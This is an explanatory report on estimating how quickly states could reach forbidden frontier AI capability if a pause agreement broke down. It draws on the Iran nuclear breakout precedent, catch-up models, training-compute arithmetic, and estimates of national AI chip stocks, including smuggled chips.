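# Comparing how fast states could reach frontier AI: chips, factories, cloud access, power and talent

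## What breakout time means for AI

Breakout time is how long a state would need, after leaving or breaking an agreement, to build what it had promised not to build. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy. For artificial intelligence, it means how long a state would take to produce a model stronger than the agreement allowed. Developers make frontier models, the strongest AI systems at a given date, by running tens of thousands of specialised processors (AI chips) together for weeks or months. These chips are expensive and few companies can make them, so most proposals for limiting AI start with controlling computing power, or "compute".

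No international agreement limits frontier AI today, though several groups have drafted one. The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios of AI development, has proposed a pause called Plan A, in which the United States and China would declare their chips, admit inspectors and train large models only in audited data centres. A government weighing such a deal would want to know how soon a rival could reach the forbidden capability if it stopped complying, and how soon it could get there itself. The answers depend on each state's breakout capacity, meaning the chips, chip factories, cloud access, electricity and skilled people it could bring to the effort. No official or agreed estimate of AI breakout time appears to exist for any country, and most of the numbers in analysts' models and proposals are illustrative.

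### The nuclear precedent

In the nuclear case, breakout time means the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Negotiators relied on it in the talks that led to the 2015 deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), estimated Iran's breakout time shortly before the deal in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. A bomb takes about 27 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and producing that from natural uranium takes about 5,000 separative work units, the measure of enrichment effort. Iran was running about 9,000 centrifuges, each providing roughly one unit a year, so it would need six to seven months. Starting from its stock of low-enriched uranium, for which much of the work was already done, would cut the time to three months. The deal therefore limited both centrifuges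 and stock, to 5,060 operating centrifuges and 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas, according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*. At one unit a year each, 5,060 centrifuges would need about a year to produce enough for a bomb from natural uranium.

The Iran nuclear deal's limits were meant to ensure that, for at least ten years, Iran would need at least a year to produce enough material for a bomb, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran's stock of enriched uranium and its number of centrifuges grew, and by May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran would probably need less than a week. Even while the deal held, the breakout estimate covered only declared plants, although US officials thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones, and it left out the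 time needed to build a weapon. A State Department official nonetheless told the Congressional Research Service that it had been a useful metric for setting negotiating goals.

### What carries over and what does not

An analyst can estimate AI breakout time in the same way as nuclear breakout time, by fixing a target, subtracting what the state already has, and dividing the remaining work by the rate at which the state can do it. AI also depends on chips, a physical input that outsiders can watch. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) recommends tracking chips rather than hunting for hidden data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is so narrow. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and it ships only about 60 a year.

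Chips are already in wide use, which was never true of weapons-grade uranium. Companies in many countries own them and earn money with them, so a large stock would already exist when a pause began. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training (splitting one training run across several sites) to let many data centres act as one, and they suggest that inspectors may need to watch even fairly small sites. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the plan's designers think they could trace 98.5% of existing chips, mostly through sales records and the size of the largest data centres. That is an estimate by advocates of the plan, and nobody has tried it.

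AI progress also speeds further progress. A strong model can write code and run experiments for its successor, whereas enriched uranium does not make centrifuges spin faster. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause between a leading and a following country, assumes that research on the same amount of compute runs ten times as fast at the end of the period studied as at its start. A developer going at full speed then needs about 15 months for the first half of the distance and about three for the second. The curve is an assumption, but any curve of similar shape complicates treaty design, because a state that stops halfway to the target has much less than half of the total time left, and only a sixth in Gan's model.

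The most awkward difference is that AI has no equivalent of the 27 kilograms. Physics fixes how much uranium a bomb needs, but nobody has agreed how much training makes a model dangerous, and the amount falls as methods improve. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, therefore expects a cap on training compute to slow progress without stopping it, because developers would keep finding better data and algorithms. Methods also spread across borders. In Gan's calibration, 81% of the following country's initial progress comes from ideas that diffuse from the leader, though he infers this share from assumed lags rather than measuring it. Iran is a partial parallel, because its experience with better centrifuges had shortened its breakout time in a way that a return to the old limits could not have fully reversed.

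### The September 2026 proposal

In September 2026, ahead of a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, an essayist proposed an AI pause on the Iranian model. The parties would choose a permitted level of AI from which a skilled, well-funded team would still need two to three years to reach gravely dangerous capability. The essayist means AI that improves itself with no human help or can enable an attack with biological weapons. Most pause proposals instead freeze models at their present level or cap the chips used in training.

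The essayist wants a longer margin than the one year used for Iran, mainly because AI breakout time is more uncertain. Enrichment proceeds at a steady rate but AI research does not, so an estimate could be wrong by a large factor. If negotiators aim for three years and the true figure is one, governments still have time to act, but they may not if negotiators aim for one year and the true figure is four months. The essayist admits that the one-year floor is somewhat arbitrary but defends it by the pace of institutions, many of which hold their top-level meetings once a year.

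The margin would have to be maintained. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, or released a model above the permitted level for anyone to download, the authority overseeing the pause could lower that level or cut the number of chips any one holder may keep. A pause with weaker models and more chips might give the same breakout time as one with stronger models and fewer chips.

Freezing AI at its current level would not reach the target, judging by the essayist's own beliefs. The essayist thinks fully self-improving AI is only one to two years away at the current pace, and that freely downloadable models are six to eight months behind the best closed ones. The essayist would therefore destroy the weights (the learned parameters that make up a trained model) of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. This demands far more than a freeze, and it rests on a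 forecast that other specialists dispute. The forecast also describes whole companies working in the open with all their chips. A state cheating with a fraction of those chips would go more slowly, but the proposal has no method for working out how much more slowly. The essayist proposes breakout time as the thing to negotiate over, but the conversion from chips and models into months still has to be done separately for each state.

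### Detection, response and the gap between parties

A long breakout time is useful only because it gives others time to act. Heinonen therefore divided Iran's one-year breakout time into time to detect and time to act. If Iran enriched openly, he expected inspectors to notice within about two weeks and the IAEA's board to act a week or two later. If Iran hid the work, he expected laboratory analysis of samples and a second round of checks to take three months or more, and disputes over the results could add many more months. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found that the early inspection system, which was designed around declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, though later and stronger systems have no known major failure.

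For AI, Gan writes the condition as an inequality. Let D be the detection time, ℓ the time needed to respond, and T the time a cheating follower needs to catch the paused leader. The leader stays ahead if D + ℓ < T, or if the pause is due to end before T runs out. The difficulty is that T shrinks. Both sides may keep building data centres during a pause, so a state that starts cheating in the second year has more chips to cheat with than it had in the first, although neither side's models have improved. In the model compute doubles every six months, and a follower that starts six months behind would need these times to catch up:

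| Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Cheating starts at once | Cheating starts at month 12 | Cheating starts at month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (main case) | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |
| 0.42 | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 1.00 (equal compute) | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |

In the main case, if inspectors need ten months to find a violation, they meet the test when the pause begins but fail it a year later, because by then the follower could catch up before anyone noticed. These figures come from a worked scenario and are not predictions about the United States or China. But breakout time shrinks whenever compute keeps growing while models do not improve, whatever the exact numbers.

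Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every cheat. Under the payoffs Gan assumes, a 32% chance of discovery in time is enough to make compliance the better choice, because a state that is caught ends up back in a race it would rather avoid. At that level of monitoring, though, 68% of attempts would still succeed, so a government that wants cheating to fail needs a much higher chance of discovery.

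In the table, a follower with the leader's compute catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two sides' models are equally strong, any secret advance puts the cheating state ahead at once. So a wide gap protects the leader against a secret breach, but it leaves the follower more exposed if the leader withdraws. Suppose one state needs six months to break out and another needs thirty. Detection and response within four months would satisfy the inequality for both, yet if the agreement collapsed, the faster state would be the only one with the forbidden capability for two years. Breakout times that are long enough when each state is considered separately can therefore still be unacceptable to the slower state. How much this matters depends on what a state could do with a temporary lead. In Gan's main case, the overtaken leader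 still finishes first once it restarts, and the breach hurts it only if the cheating state can exploit its lead in the meantime.

Analysts also need to count different chips for a secret breach than for an open collapse. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's designers, cites a colleague's median estimate that a competent covert Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. If a leading developer put, for illustration, 10% of world compute into research, the covert project would have a twentieth as much. In Gan's model, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so the project would move at about 22% of the leader's pace and need some four and a half years to do what the leader does in one, if nothing else changed. After an open collapse, a state could use every chip within its reach. The same post puts the chance that a deal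 breaks down or badly decays within ten years at about 50%, and the chance that a covert project overtakes it or is on course to do so at about 20%. Both figures are personal judgements, but they suggest that an analyst who counts only hidden chips would miss the more likely kind of failure.

When a state withdraws from an agreement openly, the others know almost immediately, so the remaining question is how much warning they get. Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, based on a case in which a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a frontier training run and starts constructing buildings for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. The fastest plan for a site that draws a gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, allows twelve months.

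### The inputs and their units

An estimate of a state's breakout capacity starts with its installed stock, the working AI chips it has on a given date. The analyst adds new chips that the state's factories could make or its buyers could import before the period ends, and rented chips in someone else's data centre, which the owner or the owner's government may be able to switch off. The electricity supply limits how many of the chips can run, and even a state with plenty of hardware needs people who have trained large models before to use it well. The analyst then combines these five factors, either by letting the scarcest one set the result or by averaging scores.

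Training effort is counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants superintelligence research halted, has drafted a treaty under which states would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP (*Summary*, 2026). Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip released in 2022, performs about 10^15 FLOP a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. One H100 would need about 32 years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A thousand would need about 12 days at full speed, or nearer five weeks at a third of full speed, which is more realistic for a large run.

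Because states own many models of chip, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, or H100e. A chip with twice the computing power of an H100 counts as two H100e. MIRI's draft covers any cluster of 16 H100e or more, and puts the capacity of one H100 at three to ten times that of most consumer PC hardware. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

US export rules use another measure, total processing performance (TPP). It multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles, so lowering precision to gain speed doesn't by itself raise the score. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800.

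TPP and FLOP both measure arithmetic, but a processor also needs a supply of data. In AI chips, this comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips mounted beside the processor. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for sale to China under the export rules, has about 15% of the H100's TPP but 96 gigabytes of HBM, compared with the H100's 80. Memory is often the constraint when running a finished model, and the H20 performs much better at this than one would expect from its TPP. Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, have made nearly all the HBM used in AI chips. A state with factories that make good processors can therefore still be unable to produce AI chips because it lacks HBM.

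## Choosing the capability target and the starting point

Before counting chips, an analyst has to decide which AI capability would count as breakout and how far the state has already progressed towards it. Depending on these two decisions, the estimated breakout time for the same hardware can range from weeks to several years.

### Which capability counts

The least demanding target is a model as strong as the best one that existed when the agreement took effect. Somebody has already built that model, so an analyst can estimate how much training it took, and the state trying to match it knows that the methods work. This target suits a state that lags but makes no sense for one that already leads, because its breakout time would be zero.

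A leading state, or either of two states with equally strong models, breaks out by getting far enough ahead to exploit its lead. Nobody has agreed how far that is. Gan measures the distance by how long a developer going at full speed would need to cover it at the start of a pause. If two states have equal models and equal compute and one of them cheats, it would need these times to open a lead of a given size:

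| Size of the lead, in months of full-speed progress | Cheating starts at once | Cheating starts at month 12 | Cheating starts at month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 12 | 12.0 months | 7.0 months | 3.9 months |
| 18 | 18.0 months | 11.2 months | 6.5 months |

Gan's developer takes eighteen months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Here too, the times shrink as compute grows. After two years, an inspection system that needs four months to find a violation would be fast enough if only the largest lead mattered, but too slow if either of the smaller leads mattered.

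Automated AI research is the target that most worries advocates of a pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which sets out MIRI's draft treaty, proposes stopping development before that point, partly because such AI could find better training methods and so make up for a shortage of chips. Nobody knows how much training this target would take, so any FLOP figure for it is a guess.

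The target also needs a date, because the frontier may move while a state is catching up. If one state cheats while the others pause, the frontier stays still and the cheating state can reach it. If the agreement collapses openly, the others restart too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines benchmark results into a single Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering) came out. If that pace resumed, a state that took a year to reach the starting frontier would still be about 14 points behind.

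### What the state starts with

A state with its own AI developers starts from their best model. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the best US ones by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months, according to an Epoch AI comparison that includes models up to December 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) later tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model did significantly worse than the latest frontier models on hacking tasks.

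Other accounts suggest a smaller gap. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the top US and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, and DW (2026) described China as just a few months behind. However, a percentage difference in scores does not convert into months, the unit a breakout estimate requires. For China, seven or eight months is a reasonable central estimate, with four and fourteen as the extremes to test. CAISI compares only released models, so the real gap could be wider or narrower if either side is holding back a stronger one.

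States with no leading developer can start from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months of progress, so the lag depends on how it is measured. Either way, a state that can run such a model starts with substantial capability. Governments cannot recall published weights, so Scher and colleagues would limit further training. They count between 50 and 100 existing models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and their draft agreement bans more than 10^23 FLOP of additional training on any model that predates it.

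A state could also steal the weights of a closed model. It would then match the frontier without a training run and need only enough chips to run the copy. Because nobody can predict a theft, two estimates of breakout time, one with a theft and one without, are more useful than an average of the two cases. Theft helps less with the harder targets, because passing the frontier still requires new research.

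A state that knows which designs work can also skip many failed experiments. Taking all these advantages together, Scher and colleagues roughly guess that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they think the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years.

### From training effort to time

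Once the target has a figure in FLOP, a short formula converts it into time:

training time = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Breakout time is preparation time plus training time. During preparation, the state collects and connects its chips, gathers data and tests its software.

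The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored would perform 8 × 10^15 FLOP a second at 50% utilisation and need about four years to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume that the cluster trains with 8-bit numbers. An H100 processes these about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, and under the draft, each 8-bit operation counts as a full FLOP. On their assumptions, the same cluster could do 10^23 FLOP of further training on an open-weight model in 73 days, so the limit on further training is easier to break in secret than the 10^24 limit.

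Training a frontier model from scratch on 16 chips is infeasible. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, though it marks the estimate as speculative. The table shows how long that much compute, and ten times as much, would take on the small cluster and in a state with one million H100e at 30% utilisation. The one million figure is illustrative, and a state with a tenth as many chips would need ten times as long.

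| Training effort | 16 H100s, 50% utilisation | One million H100e, 30% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (limit in MIRI's draft) | 4 years | 56 minutes |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (estimate for Grok 4) | 1,980 years | 19 days |
| 5 × 10^27 FLOP (ten times as much) | 19,800 years | 193 days |

A state with a million chips could exceed the training compute limit in MIRI's proposed treaty within an hour, but it would gain very little, because anyone can already download DeepSeek-V3, which took about three times the permitted amount to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave a buffer against better training methods. An analyst should therefore base the FLOP target on the capability that other states fear, not on the treaty's limit.

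With so many chips, preparation could easily take longer than training. MIRI's draft gives states 120 days to bring their chips together at declared sites. If assembling chips for a breakout took that long, preparation would last about six times as long as the 19-day training run.

### Why the FLOP figure is uncertain

Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that better methods cut the FLOP needed for a given capability threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today would take about 2 × 10^24 in five years. The 16-chip cluster would then need about eight years instead of 1,980, provided the model fitted in its memory. The minimum size of cluster that inspectors have to watch would also fall threefold each year, which is why MIRI's draft restricts research as well as chips.

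The rate is an average, and progress can come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, by itself cut the training requirement 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A state that secretly made a similar discovery could finish the 193-day run in 27 days while other governments still expected it to take 193.

Epoch AI's figures for individual models offer a rough check. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scored 126 on the index in March 2023. DeepSeek-R1 took less than a fifth as much and scored 139 in January 2025. If the two had scored the same, the compute needed for that score would have fallen about 2.5-fold a year, and R1's much higher score suggests a faster fall. But Grok 4 took about 120 times as much training compute as Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released four months later, and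 scored only two points higher (147 against 145). On a million H100e, Grok 4's training run would take 19 days and Kimi's about four hours.

That comparison probably understates the compute a state would need to break out, because Moonshot could learn from stronger existing models and a state trying to pass the frontier could not. Models with similar benchmark scores may also differ in ways the benchmarks miss. Still, the spread is so wide that an analyst should give the FLOP figure as a range covering at least a factor of ten. The yearly rate of decline also needs a range, because the threefold figure dates from 2024, when reasoning models had only just appeared. Over three years, a twofold yearly fall would cut 5 × 10^26 FLOP to about 6 × 10^25, and a fivefold yearly fall would cut it to 4 × 10^24.

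Experiments, by contrast, raise the compute requirement. The formula counts only the final training run, but developers first train many smaller models to test data, designs and settings, and some large runs fail. If experiments took three times as much compute as the final run (a figure chosen only for illustration), the state with a million chips would need 77 days instead of 19. For the larger run, the total would be more than two years instead of 193 days. How much experimenting a state needs depends on its target. A state that follows a known recipe can skip most of it, whereas automating AI research would consist almost entirely of experiments, so the length of one training run is a poor guide for that target.

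### Gan's catch-up model

Gan avoids choosing a FLOP figure and models the rate of progress instead. His follower advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's ideas. If the leader halts, the follower closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month through ideas alone. Let G be the gap when the leader halts, a the follower's own research speed, and δ the share of the gap that ideas close each month. If a stays constant, the follower catches up after

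T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Borrowed ideas help the follower less as the gap narrows, so it has to close the last part mostly through its own research. In his main case, catching up therefore takes 12 months, twice the follower's lag.

Those 12 months describe a very weak follower, whose own research runs at the speed that 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. Gan also works out the case of a follower that borrows no ideas. In that case

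T = 12 × log2(1 + (1 − 2^(−L/12)) × 2^(−d/12) / κ)

where L is the lag in months, d is the month of the pause in which cheating starts, and κ is the follower's research capacity relative to the leader's, which grows with the square root of compute. With a six-month lag and the leader's compute, this gives 4.4 months, less than the lag itself because compute has grown since the leader covered the same ground. With half the leader's compute the follower needs six months, and with a quarter it needs eight.

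Gan took both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project rather than from data, then chose the follower's research speed and the diffusion rate to reproduce them. He also assumed how fast compute grows and how much it speeds up research. The share of the follower's initial progress that comes from borrowed ideas depends heavily on the assumed lag. In the constant-speed version of the model, with the catch-up time held at 12 months, that share is 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag.

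The length of the scenario matters much less. When Gan doubled the time the leader needs at full speed from 18 to 36 months and refitted the model, the follower's catch-up time after two years of pause rose only from 5.7 to 5.8 months. Slowing the spread of ideas by half lengthens the catch-up time at the start of the pause from 12 to 14.9 months, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months.

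China's measured lag of seven or eight months happens to be close to Gan's six, but he did not base the follower's 1.7% on a count of any country's chips. An analyst applying the model to a real state would first have to replace that figure, which could move the result from 12 months towards 4.4 or below.

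## Counting the AI chips a state holds

To replace Gan's assumed research speed with a real one, an analyst has to count the follower's chips. There are four ways to do this: divide chip makers' sales among the buyers, add up customs records, list the known data centres, and estimate how many chips smugglers have moved. Epoch AI has published figures from all four. Its estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5% to 15%, largely because each method counts something different.

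### Location, ownership and use

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, mentions a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, where the Chinese company ByteDance uses chips owned by Oracle, a US cloud company. Customs records would place those chips in Malaysia, while a list of owners would assign them to the United States and a count by use would assign them to China. An analyst who adds up figures from different methods can therefore count the same chip more than once.

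For breakout, counting chips by location is the best starting point, because a government can most easily take over chips on its own territory. Ownership is a useful check and shows which chips a foreign company might switch off. Use is the least reliable guide, since a state may lose access to chips it rents abroad as soon as an agreement fails. ChinaTalk's median estimate is that Chinese companies rent about a million H100e abroad. The stocks at the end of this section exclude those chips.

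Counting chips by owner or by user gives nearly the same total for the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, but they rent them mainly from other US companies.

### From sales to owners

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers the largest AI chip designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. These companies rarely disclose how many chips they sell, so the paper usually estimates the number from financial figures. AMD, for example, reported more than $5 billion in AI chip revenue for 2024. If every chip had been its main model, which cost $10,000 to $15,000, AMD would have sold between 330,000 and 500,000. The full calculation repeats this many times with different prices and mixes of models to produce a range of estimates.

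*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) uses other evidence where revenue doesn't help estimate chip numbers. Amazon has put about 1.3 million of its Trainium2 chips in two large campuses. The paper estimates that this is about half of all Trainium2 chips, for a total of 2.5 million. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts, whose estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips.

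The next step is to divide the chips among owners. Nvidia regularly reports that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data centre revenue, and financial analysts estimate how much each one buys. Epoch AI checks these estimates against the companies' capital spending. Analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data centre revenue, but that would have meant Nvidia chips took a shrinking part of Meta's budget in 2025, while Meta was spending heavily on AI, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. For China, it counts the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, a portion of earlier sales, and all of Huawei's output.

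At the end of 2025, the world total was about 20 million H100e. Epoch AI found that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of it, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about 5 million H100e. Adding xAI (about 550,000) and the cloud company CoreWeave (about 850,000) brings the US-owned share to roughly 78%. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Most of the remaining chips probably belong to smaller cloud companies, some of them in government-backed projects in countries such as France, Canada and Singapore. The public data don't show how many each country has.

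### Customs records and lists of clusters

Customs records show where chips went, regardless of who bought them. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% in the rest of the world.

Trade statistics can count the same chip more than once because they record each border crossing, and a chip may cross several borders before anyone installs it. American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025) reports that South Korea, a major chip maker, imports more semiconductors from the United States than it sells there. Customs offices can also disagree about the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports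 to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. Because of such gaps, a count based on Chinese import records can include hardware that is missing from the sellers' accounts.

Epoch AI's list of clusters is built from individual sites and gives each one's location, owner and, in some cases, users. As of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power on the list and China had 15%, the same shares that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports. The list is most useful for finding large sites. It is a weaker measure of a country's total because it includes only clusters that researchers could find. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese entries as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. This lower bound applies to the amount of China's computing power, not to its 15% share, which would be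 too high if the researchers missed a larger proportion of the US total than of the Chinese one.

The entries also need filtering before they are added up. Many are plans, some are possible duplicates, and others are later phases of a site already on the list. One is a rumoured Meta campus, which Epoch AI marks as unlikely and estimates at 20 million H100e. Including it would double the world total.

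The three estimates of China's share, 5%, 10% and 15%, can be partly reconciled. The 5% ownership figure is for the end of 2025 and excludes smuggled chips, which would add about three percentage points, and chips from smaller Chinese designers, which would add about one. Including both brings it close to the 10% from customs records. The 15% is older, and Epoch AI says China's share of chip ownership has fallen over time, but the way researchers find clusters may explain as much of the difference as that decline does.

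### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have supplied them since then. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate the amount smuggled. One tracks chips diverted from legitimate supply chains, and the other measures the black market inside China. Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and enter the black market, so in principle the two totals should match.

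To measure diversion, the researchers compiled indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which cover about 282,000 H100e of allegedly diverted or missing chips. Two cases account for most of that total. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed servers on to China, and Epoch AI converts that sum to about 141,000 H100e. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 chips would equal about 111,000 H100e.

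Most of these allegations are unproven, and some of the chips may not have reached China. Epoch AI therefore discounts them, for example by using a range for Megaspeed's chips that starts at zero. It then scales up for undetected smuggling, which affects the estimate most. Its median assumption, based partly on tax evasion, is that investigators detect 25% of the trade. If the whole 282,000 were genuine, a 25% detection rate would imply 1.1 million H100e, an 80% rate about 350,000, and a 10% rate about 2.8 million. After the discounts, the diversion route gives a median of about 530,000.

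For the resale route, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one moves. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each moving 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Middling values of 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each give 120,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes these sellers handle about 82% of the trade, because some buyers import directly, which raises the total to nearly 150,000. Over both years, this route gives a median of about 700,000 H100e.

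Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000 H100e smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of all the compute in China, and the top of the range is more than half. The combined range is narrower than the range for either estimate alone because Epoch AI averaged the two sets of simulated results. Averaging justifies a narrower range when the errors in the two estimates are independent, but these estimates share evidence, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat wider. For instance, Supermicro servers feature in both the indictment and press reports on the Chinese black market.

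Earlier estimates were lower. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. ChinaTalk added its own estimate for 2025. The table gives medians and 90% ranges in H100 equivalents (H100e), following Epoch AI's comparison.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
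|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | not covered | not covered |
| ChinaTalk | uses the CNAS estimate | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The Epoch AI and CNAS estimates differ more in H100e than in number of chips, because Epoch AI thinks fewer of the chips smuggled in 2024 were older, weaker A100s. ChinaTalk counted each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as a full H100, so its total exceeds the sum of the first two years' figures in the table. All three ranges overlap, but this is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI modelled its resale route on CNAS's method.

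One new case can also change the estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when news of the Supermicro case came out. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, studied six months of government records and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips.

The Malaysian trade gap provides a rough check on Epoch AI's estimate using a different kind of data. At the Supermicro case's ratio of value to computing power, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e, roughly a quarter of Epoch AI's median. This assumes that all the unrecorded servers were AI servers of a similar mix, which nobody has established. Still, a single route of that size makes the bottom of Epoch AI's range look less likely than the middle.

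### Corrections to the count

Sales figures overstate how many chips a state can use, because some have failed or been retired and others do not yet have a data center to run in. Epoch AI does not deduct retired chips and expects the effect to be small, since most of the world's compute is new. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that rate had always held, chips more than three years old would make up about 6% of total computing power.

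Chip retirement matters more for China, which bought many of its legal chips early. The A100s, A800s and H800s that Chinese companies acquired by late 2023 total about 217,000 H100e, roughly a tenth of the compute in the country. Smuggled chips may also break down sooner or stay broken longer, because Nvidia would not service large clusters of them. ChinaTalk doesn't deduct burnt-out chips either.

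Delivery also comes well before use. Nvidia records a sale when it hands chips to its immediate customer, often a company that builds servers, and installation can take weeks or months more. CoreWeave had about 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025, but only about 781,000 were in working data centres, so 8% were not yet in use. With the stock growing 2.5-fold a year, an average delay of three months would mean that a fifth of all chips sold were not yet running.

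Analysts can also count chips twice. Nvidia's sales figures already include smuggled chips, so anyone who adds them to China's stock has to subtract them from someone else's. Epoch AI assumes that they came from smaller buyers rather than the big US cloud companies. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that its dataset had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips under both Oracle and "Other". This had inflated the world total by about a million H100e, nearly as much as all the chips that China had bought legally or made.

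Gaps in coverage have the opposite effect. Epoch AI's sales data leave out every Chinese designer except Huawei. ChinaTalk counts nine others, including Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon, and estimates that they have sold about 200,000 H100e between them. An omission of that size would be negligible for the United States, but it is about a tenth of China's total.

### What H100-equivalents hide

Epoch AI and ChinaTalk convert chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) by comparing their peak speeds in 8-bit calculations. This is a reasonable guide to training performance, but it leaves out memory, the links between chips, and software.

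The H20 shows how much memory can matter. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of these chips, which count as only 224,000 H100e but hold as much high-bandwidth memory as 1.8 million H100s. A state that had stolen a model's weights could therefore run far more copies than its H100e total implies, although training a new model would still be slow. Epoch AI has since built an index for running models that includes memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold.

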